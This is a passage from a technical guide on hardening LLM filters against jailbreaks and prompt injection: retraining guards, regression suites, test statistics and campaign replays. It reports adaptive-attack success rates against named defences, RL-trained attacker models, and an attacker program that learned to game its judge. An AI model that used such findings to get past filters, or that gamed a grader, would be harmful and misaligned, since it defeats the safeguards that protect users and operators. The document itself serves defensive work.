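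Training on generated examples can also make a filter block harmless requests. If every prompt in the new training set contains a role-play, the filter may learn to block role-play. To reduce this risk, the operator can have the same model write harmless requests in the same style and label them as permitted. This is less important when the attack uses a long, distinctive template, because hardly anyone uses one innocently.

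### Five ways to update a filter

*Rapid Response* is also the most direct comparison of filter types after a new attack, because all five defences had the same captured examples, generated prompts and harmless prompts.

- **Fine-tuned guard.** The researchers trained Llama Guard 2 further on the attacks and the harmless prompts.
- **Regular expressions.** A language model wrote patterns and kept revising them to match the attacks without matching a set of harmless prompts.
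- **Embedding classifier.** An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a simple statistical classifier learned to separate attacks from harmless prompts.
- **Guard with examples.** The guard stayed as it was, but the service showed it the five known attacks most similar to each incoming prompt.
- **Added instruction.** A language model wrote a defensive text that the service appended to every user's prompt.

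| Defence | Same strategies, after one example of each | Unseen variants | Effect of adding generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Success cut by 99.6% | Success cut by 93.6% | Average success fell from 12% to 1.3% |
| Regular expressions | Success cut more than 15-fold | Much weaker | Average success roughly halved |
| Embedding classifier | Improved more slowly | Much weaker | Average success roughly halved |
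| Guard with examples | Improved more slowly | Held up better than the embedding classifier | No figure |
| Added instruction | Improved more slowly | Sometimes better than on the same strategies | Hardly any |

The fine-tuned guard clearly did best. If an attack and its variant had each worked on 40% of requests, the guard would reduce their success rates to about 0.2% and about 2.6%, respectively. Without any generated prompts, though, the added instruction did better than either the guard or the regular expressions, so the ranking depends on the operator generating those prompts.

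The regular expressions worked very well against the original attack but lost much of their value when somebody changed it, largely as the comparison of string and shape filters would suggest. The embedding classifier also lost much of its value, which is perhaps more surprising because it doesn't depend on exact wording. A filter won't necessarily generalise just because it uses a language model.

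Peng and colleagues wrote the variants themselves before any filter had adapted, whereas a real attacker would revise prompts after seeing the updated filter block them. The 93.6% therefore measures protection only against variants written in advance. An automated campaign could concentrate on the few per cent that still pass. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how the rapid response works may design attacks around it, and they call for more research. The guard and target models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking of the defences is more likely to hold today than the exact percentages.

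### A quick rule while the guard trains

An operator can use the two strongest methods in sequence. It can write a string rule or a masked template within minutes to stop exact copies of the attack, then replace it once a retrained guard is ready.

Suppose a jailbreak produces 1,000 harmful answers a day and the new guard takes four days to train and test. Without a rule in the meantime, the jailbreak produces about 4,000 harmful answers. If the operator adds a rule after an hour and it stops 80% of the attempts, the total falls to about 830. If the attackers rewrite their prompts after the first day and the rule then stops only 20%, the total is about 2,600 and most of the rule's benefit is lost.

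However, the rewritten prompts are better training material than a model's imitations because real attackers evolved them. The operator can collect them by watching for prompts that nearly match the rule, add them to the guard's training set, and generate more examples from each.

Once the guard blocks the attack reliably, the operator should set the rule back to logging, as with any other stale rule.

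While the guard trains, the operator can also lower the existing classifier's threshold for the affected subject or pass flagged requests to a less capable model. Both measures affect many honest users, so they make more sense for a jailbreak with a high capability gain than for one that produces insults.

### Checking legitimate traffic and releasing

All five defences in *Rapid Response* refused more harmless prompts after the update, though Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable. The fine-tuned guard had the smallest increase, partly because they had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

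That test was fairly easy. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, whose compilers had filtered out inappropriate content, so prompts from toxicologists and crime writers were probably underrepresented. The guard also trained on WildChat prompts, and the researchers note that it had most likely not been exposed to the collection before that training. Some of its good result may therefore come from adapting to that source. An operator should expect more false positives on its own traffic, particularly on the attack's subject.

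The best check is to run the old and new versions on the same day's prompts and look at where they disagree. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 of a million prompts. The new one blocks 1,300, including 450 that the old one allowed, but allows 150 that the old one blocked. The net increase of 300 understates the change, and the 450 newly blocked prompts are the ones to read. They show whether the update is mainly stopping the attack campaign (if, say, 400 of them come from it) or mainly blocking legitimate customers (if 420 are legitimate).

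A reviewer can read 450 prompts in about a day. Reviewing a random sample instead would not work, because 1,000 prompts drawn from the million would include, on average, fewer than one of the 450.

Releasing a change to 1% of users before everyone else, as software teams often do, works less well for filters. An attacker with accounts in both groups can send the same prompt from each and learn what the new filter does, while the attack continues on every account that still has the old one. The operator can avoid both problems by running the new filter on all traffic for a few hours without acting on its results, then switching everyone over at once. The new filter has to pass the regression suite before the switch, and the operator still needs the old version ready in case the new one starts blocking a large customer's ordinary work.

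### How quickly an unchanged filter decays

A filter that nobody updates gets worse even without an incident. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week, adding the new prompts to the training set and treating the detector's own labels for them as correct. They used no human labels after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. It worked as well as retraining each week on prompts that people had labelled.

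This improvement required very few resources, but the conditions were favourable. The jailbreaks were universal, written by hand and each contained in a single prompt, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector. Many of the jailbreaks came from a public website, and the researchers sampled those in proportion to their votes. Popular jailbreaks stay popular for months, so this sampling probably made the week-to-week change look more gradual than it is in an automated campaign.

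Self-labelling depends on that gradual change. A slightly altered jailbreak resembles the old ones enough for the detector to label it correctly, and the next version then learns from the alteration. But if the detector labels an entirely new attack harmless, the next version learns to treat similar prompts as harmless. Piet and colleagues say that the method fails on completely novel attacks, and they developed active monitoring to find those separately. An operator can also have people label a small sample each week, especially prompts near the threshold, and test every new version on a set of prompts that no version has trained on.

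A weekly update schedule is also slow compared with an automated campaign. If the UK AI Security Institute had spread its attack on Anthropic's classifiers over 100 accounts, the attack would have fitted between two updates. Retraining more often would help, but when a method can keep producing new jailbreaks, the provider also has to close the attacker's accounts.

### Harms that happen before the fix

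However good the new filter is, it does nothing about answers that users already have. With successes arriving at a steady rate,

harmful answers before the fix = successes per day × (days to notice + days to repair)

In the earlier example, the service sends 50 harmful answers a day and reviewers check a 1% sample. On average, they see the first harmful answer when the service has sent 100, which takes about two days. If the repair takes four more days, the service sends about 300 harmful answers in total. Doubling the sample to 2% would shorten detection by one day and prevent 50 of them. Cutting the repair from four days to one would prevent 150, which is a reason to automate the training and testing steps before any attack arrives.

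A service can recover from three hundred scam messages. Peng and colleagues think rapid response suits harms of this kind, where each failure does limited damage, and attacks that require a long series of exchanges with the jailbroken model. An attacker who needs the model's help every day for a month loses most of it if the fix arrives in the first week. They warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single answer can do serious harm. For those subjects, the operator has to set a strict threshold from the start and accept more false positives, because someone may already have used the first bad answer by the time a reviewer finds it.

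## Regression-testing against newly generated attacks

A retrained filter may stop the attack that prompted the update but let through one that the old version blocked. Operators check for this with a regression suite, a stored set of attacks and legitimate prompts that they rerun after every change to the model or its filters. Software companies have long tested their products this way, but they rarely face adversaries who adapt to get past the tests. Because jailbreak attackers do adapt, the suite also has to include attacks created since the last run.

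### What the suite holds

| Part | Problem it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Past successful attacks | An old repair no longer works | The operator has usually trained the filter on them |
| Newly generated variants | The filter recognises only the stored wording | They resemble attacks the operator already knows |
| Attacks tuned to the current defence | Weaknesses that nobody has used yet | They take the most computing and staff time |
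| Legitimate prompts that resemble attacks | The filter blocks too much | They go out of date as customers change |

The operator should store each past attack with its severity rating and the settings under which it worked, because a different system instruction or reply length can change the result. It can generate variants with the method it uses to broaden a filter's training data, but it needs a new batch for each run. For attacks tuned to the current defence, the operator gives a red team or an attacker program a fixed number of calls to break it.

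Without legitimate prompts in the test set, a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Good ones to include are wrongly blocked prompts that customers complained about and, as in retraining, harmless requests written in the same style as each attack.

### How published defences did against adaptive attacks

Many researchers have tested their defences only on stored attacks or on general attack programs not tuned to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

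Only two of the 12 tests used jailbreaks, and the attacks succeeded on 98% and 100% of those requests. The other ten concerned prompt injection. For seven of these defences, the researchers published results for one stored attack template and for an automated search on the same tasks:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: stored attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: stored attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
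|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the stored attack never worked, even with no defence. An operator relying on that attack would have concluded that the model was already safe and that all seven defences were equally good. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks, which is why the suite needs to include legitimate tasks as well as attacks.

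The search had up to 800 calls per task but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. When it succeeded, the first success took a median of 13 to 110 calls, depending on the model and defence. A few hundred calls per task therefore seem enough for a routine test with this kind of search. The search had advantages that a real attacker might not have, including access to the detectors' confidence scores.

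Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each combination and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. An operator can reasonably run automated attacks first and give human testers the cases where those attacks fail.

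### Testing loops at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The attacks are prompt injections, but the same method can also be used to test against jailbreaks.

The team first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The team then ran its attacker programs directly against Gemini 2.5, and a version of TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time in a test involving a calendar. The team acknowledges that replaying only the old attacks would have made the new model look more robust than it was.

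Old attacks are still worth keeping. DeepMind tested 24 combinations of attack and defence on Gemini 2.0, and in eight of them, attacks developed without the defence did better than attacks tuned to it. The researchers suspect that some defences give the attacker's program misleading feedback without being any stronger. If a search fails, the operator should also try attacks that succeeded against an undefended copy of the model.

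OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for prompt injection attacks on Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that acts for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent, rewarding attempts that worked. The attacker can try each idea in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders never see, before choosing its final attempt.

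When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent on it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the results to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and imitates techniques from real attacks. By December 2025, OpenAI had released a recently retrained agent to all Atlas users.

According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. The company gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each round helps. Even if the attacker started failing, the agent might only have learned to resist that particular attacker, so an operator that trains against one attacker program needs a different one for testing.

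### Keeping test attacks out of the training data

DeepMind kept the conversations, the private data and some of the tools in its tests separate from those in its training. It trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that misused email but saved the calendar for testing. TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% on email, but only from 100% to 94.6% on the calendar. A test on email alone would have made the training look much more effective against TAP. The other two attacks succeeded much less often on both tools. DeepMind notes that it used the same attack programs in training and testing, so the results don't show how well the model would resist other methods.

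For jailbreaks, the operator should hold back whole attack methods and campaigns for the test set. If it generates 1,000 variants of one captured prompt and splits them at random, the test set will consist of near copies of the training set. It should split the captured attacks first, then generate variants separately on each side. A similarity check between the two sets, such as the masked-template match, can catch copies that came from different sources.

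Test prompts can also leak into training data through the service's logs. If the operator retrains a filter every week on recent traffic, that traffic will include the red team's prompts, so the operator has to tag the test accounts and exclude them. Developers can also overfit to the suite without training on it, for instance by trying 30 thresholds and keeping the one with the best score. To limit this, the operator can keep a sealed set of attacks that nobody uses until a release is otherwise ready. Once developers have studied a failure from the sealed set, that attack belongs with the past attacks, and the sealed set needs a new one in its place.

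### Tools that replay and tools that regenerate

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable code, so an operator doesn't have to build all this itself. One AI agent plans the program, another writes it and a third checks it against the plan. The researchers reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, so an operator can add a published method to its suite the same day.

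On average, the reproduced attacks had a success rate 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers reported, but individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high, with an average gap of 5.7 points. The system made an extra repair attempt when a result was more than 10 points too low, but not when it was too high. Without those extra attempts, the average would have been about two points lower, according to the paper's figures. An operator should run the same attack code on its old and new versions rather than compare the new version with a published number, because the gap between reproduced and published results may be larger than the change it is looking for.

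When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models, the results depended heavily on the attack. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b completely resisted 15 attacks, and the average success rate was 9%, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time. A test suite of five attacks chosen at random from the 30 would have a one in six chance of including that attack. Adding different attacks therefore helps more than adding more prompts for the same attack.

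Only six of the 30 attacks revise their prompts based on the target's replies. The rest don't adapt to the current defence, so running the whole collection doesn't replace an adaptive test.

*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source scanner that mostly sends fixed sets of prompts, up to thousands in a run. The scanner can also paraphrase or re-encode them, and it includes an attacker model that writes new prompts in response to the target's replies. It saves every successful prompt and reply in a separate log, from which an operator can add to its collection of past attacks. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* advises against basing a release decision on garak scores alone, and lists three new versions of garak between May and September 2026. A new version may contain different prompts, so the operator should rerun the scan on the old model whenever it updates the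 scanner.

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT both to run benchmarks and to look for new jailbreaks. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that the team had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations.

| Tool | What it replays | What it regenerates | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Fixed sets of prompts | Altered copies, and some new prompts from an attacker model | A quick baseline after each change |
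| Jailbreak Foundry | Published attack methods | Prompts, by running each method again on the current model | Adding new published attacks |
| PyRIT | Benchmarks | New attacks that a red team searches for | Testing before a major release |

### How many attempts a result needs

Suppose a suite makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

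(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

If every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate. The bound is 1% after 300 failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the true rate were 1%, a program making 1,000 calls a day would get about ten harmful answers daily. The bound also applies only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, and attacks designed around the defence will not.

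Comparing two versions takes even more attempts. Suppose attacks succeed in 10 of 500 attempts on the old version and 20 of 500 on the new one. The success rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but if all the attempts are independent, the usual test gives

*z* = (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ √(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 1.85

The 0.03 is the success rate for both versions combined. The test statistic is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and the *p*-value is about 0.06. A one-sided test, which checks only for an increase, gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, which would be significant. The operator should therefore choose the test before seeing the results.

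The new version may be less safe than the old one even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Here, the 95% confidence interval for the change in attack success rate runs from a fall of 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 4.1. With 500 attempts per version, the two-sided test would miss a real doubling from 2% to 4% more than half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the operator needs about 1,140 attempts per version.

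#### Paired comparison

The operator can learn more from the same 500 prompts by sending each one to both versions and looking at where the results differ. Suppose 8 prompts succeed on both versions, 2 only on the old one and 12 only on the new one. The totals are still 10 and 20. If the versions were equally good, the 14 prompts with different results should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time, so the new version is probably weaker.

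If no prompt had succeeded in both runs, the split would have been 20 to 10, and chance produces a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. The totals alone don't distinguish these cases, so the operator has to save the result for each prompt.

An adaptive attack sends different prompts to each version, so the operator has to pair results by harmful request rather than by prompt. The operator gives the attack the same number of calls per request on both versions and compares which requests each version answered.

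#### Repeated runs

A language model can refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. If a past attack still works 20% of the time, a single run will miss it four times out of five, while ten runs will catch it 89% of the time. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, gives this randomness as one reason to test at scale. Repeated tests let a team estimate how likely a failure is.

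But ten runs of the same prompt are less informative than ten different prompts. If *m* is the number of runs per prompt and *ρ* the correlation between them, then

equivalent independent attempts = total attempts ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If 50 prompts are run ten times each and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.5, the 500 attempts provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. Variants of one captured attack are also correlated. The calculations for 300 and 500 attempts would greatly understate the uncertainty if the attempts came from a few dozen prompts.

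### When the judge changes

If a suite's automated judge changes, the measured success rate can rise or fall even though the service hasn't changed.

Suppose 10 of 500 replies are harmful, and the judge flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It reports about 12 successful attacks. If a new version of the judge wrongly flags 2.5%, it reports about 22, and the operator might block a good release. A judge that starts missing harmful replies is more dangerous, because it makes a weaker filter look better.

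To detect this drift, the operator can save old replies and have the judge score them again before each run. It also needs a few hundred replies that people have labelled, so that it can tell which version of the judge is right. If the judge catches a share *r* of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the operator can correct the measured rate:

corrected success rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

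In the example, the new judge's 4.4% becomes 1.9%, close to the true 2%. The correction's accuracy depends on the estimate of *f*, and five errors in 200 labelled replies would be consistent with values of *f* from about 1% to 6%. When successes are this rare, it's easier to have someone read all 22 flagged replies and check a sample of the others for harmful ones the judge missed.

An attacker program can also exploit the judge. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to earn high scores without defeating the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. An operator that trains an attacker on the judge's scores should do the same, or it may spend time fixing a weakness that doesn't exist.

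### When to run the suite and what blocks a release

Past attacks and legitimate prompts are quick to run, so the operator can test with them after every change, even to a single string rule. New variants are worth testing after each change to a model or guard, and about once a week between changes. Adaptive tests belong before major releases and on a regular schedule, because attackers' tools improve even when the service stays the same. A business that uses another company's model should also run the suite whenever that company updates the model. The tests should follow the same route as customers' requests, so that they also check the connection between the filters and the service.

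One severe past attack that works again should block a release, however good the average is. For the variants, the operator can set the largest acceptable increase in the success rate, say two percentage points, and block the release unless the whole confidence interval is below that limit. The earlier change from 10 to 20 successes would fail, even though the increase wasn't statistically significant. This rule also blocks some good releases. With a true success rate of 2% and 500 attempts per version, an unchanged filter would fail nearly four times in ten. Reducing that to two in ten takes about 770 attempts per version.

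In adaptive tests, a new universal jailbreak on a severe subject should block the release if the attacker found it with no more calls, accounts and money than the operator expects real attackers to have. Tests on legitimate prompts need a limit on the overall false positive rate and separate limits for groups such as clinicians and security engineers, because a high rate in one group may not show up in the overall rate.

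An operator that tests 40 categories separately at the 5% level has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Before blocking anything, it can retest a suspicious category with new attempts, as long as it judges the second result without considering the first.

Blocking a release also leaves the old filter in place. If attackers are already using a severe jailbreak against that filter, a slightly higher false positive rate may be the lesser problem. The operator can allow an exception with an expiry date, so the temporary filter doesn't become permanent.

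### Replaying whole campaigns

A test that sends separate prompts from an unrestricted account does not measure the effect of rate limits, rejection counters or bans. DeepMind deliberately assumed that its attackers faced no rate limits or monitoring. An operator has to test these measures with whole attack campaigns.

Suppose an update halves the success rate of attacks from 2% to 1%. It also makes the model give vague, harmless answers to many attacks that it used to refuse, so the share of attempts logged as rejections falls from 50% to 10%. The service closes an account at its sixth rejection:

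| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 2% | 1% |
| Attempts logged as rejections | 50% | 10% |
| Average attempts before the account closes | 12 | 60 |
| Harmful answers from 100 accounts | 24 | 60 |

The new version looks twice as good as the old one in a test of single prompts, but it gives an attacker with 100 accounts two and a half times as many harmful answers. The operator could fix this by making the service count vague answers too.

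The quickest campaign test replays recorded events through all the account-level rules, extending the earlier check of a proposed rate limit. Each record needs the time, the account, the prompt, the result, and anything that links accounts, such as a shared payment method. With a simulated clock, a week of traffic can run in minutes, so the operator can compare many thresholds. But a replay can't show how an attacker would react to a new rule. Once the rule would have closed an account, the rest of that account's recorded events could not have happened, and a real attacker might have slowed down or opened another account.

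The operator therefore also needs to run live attack simulations on a separate copy of the service, with all limits and bans active. The red team's program gets a fixed amount of money, time and accounts, and can change its behaviour when the service responds. The simulations should include a fast campaign on one account, a slow one mixed with harmless requests, one spread over many accounts, and one that needs only a few calls per harmful request. For each campaign, the operator records how many harmful answers the service gave before stopping it, and how much money, time and how many accounts were used.

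These tests don't have to produce dangerous material. The operator can set the test copy's filters to forbid a harmless subject, such as volcanoes, and count the answers on that subject. This works for testing counters and bans but not the model's own refusals, because the model was trained to refuse real harms.

Each campaign counts as only one attempt in the statistics, so if none of 20 independent campaigns succeeds, the 95% upper bound on their success rate is still about 14%. Replaying records is fast enough to try thousands of variations in timing and the number of accounts, so the operator can save live simulations for the variations that came closest to succeeding.

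Each campaign should run alongside a normal day's traffic, with personal details removed, so the operator can count the honest accounts the new rules would restrict. That traffic should include a company's overnight batch of 20,000 emails, a clinic whose notes often trigger the self-harm filter, and a school that opens 200 accounts in an hour. If a lower threshold stops the campaign two hours sooner but also suspends the clinic, the operator should try a stricter filter or human review before suspending accounts.
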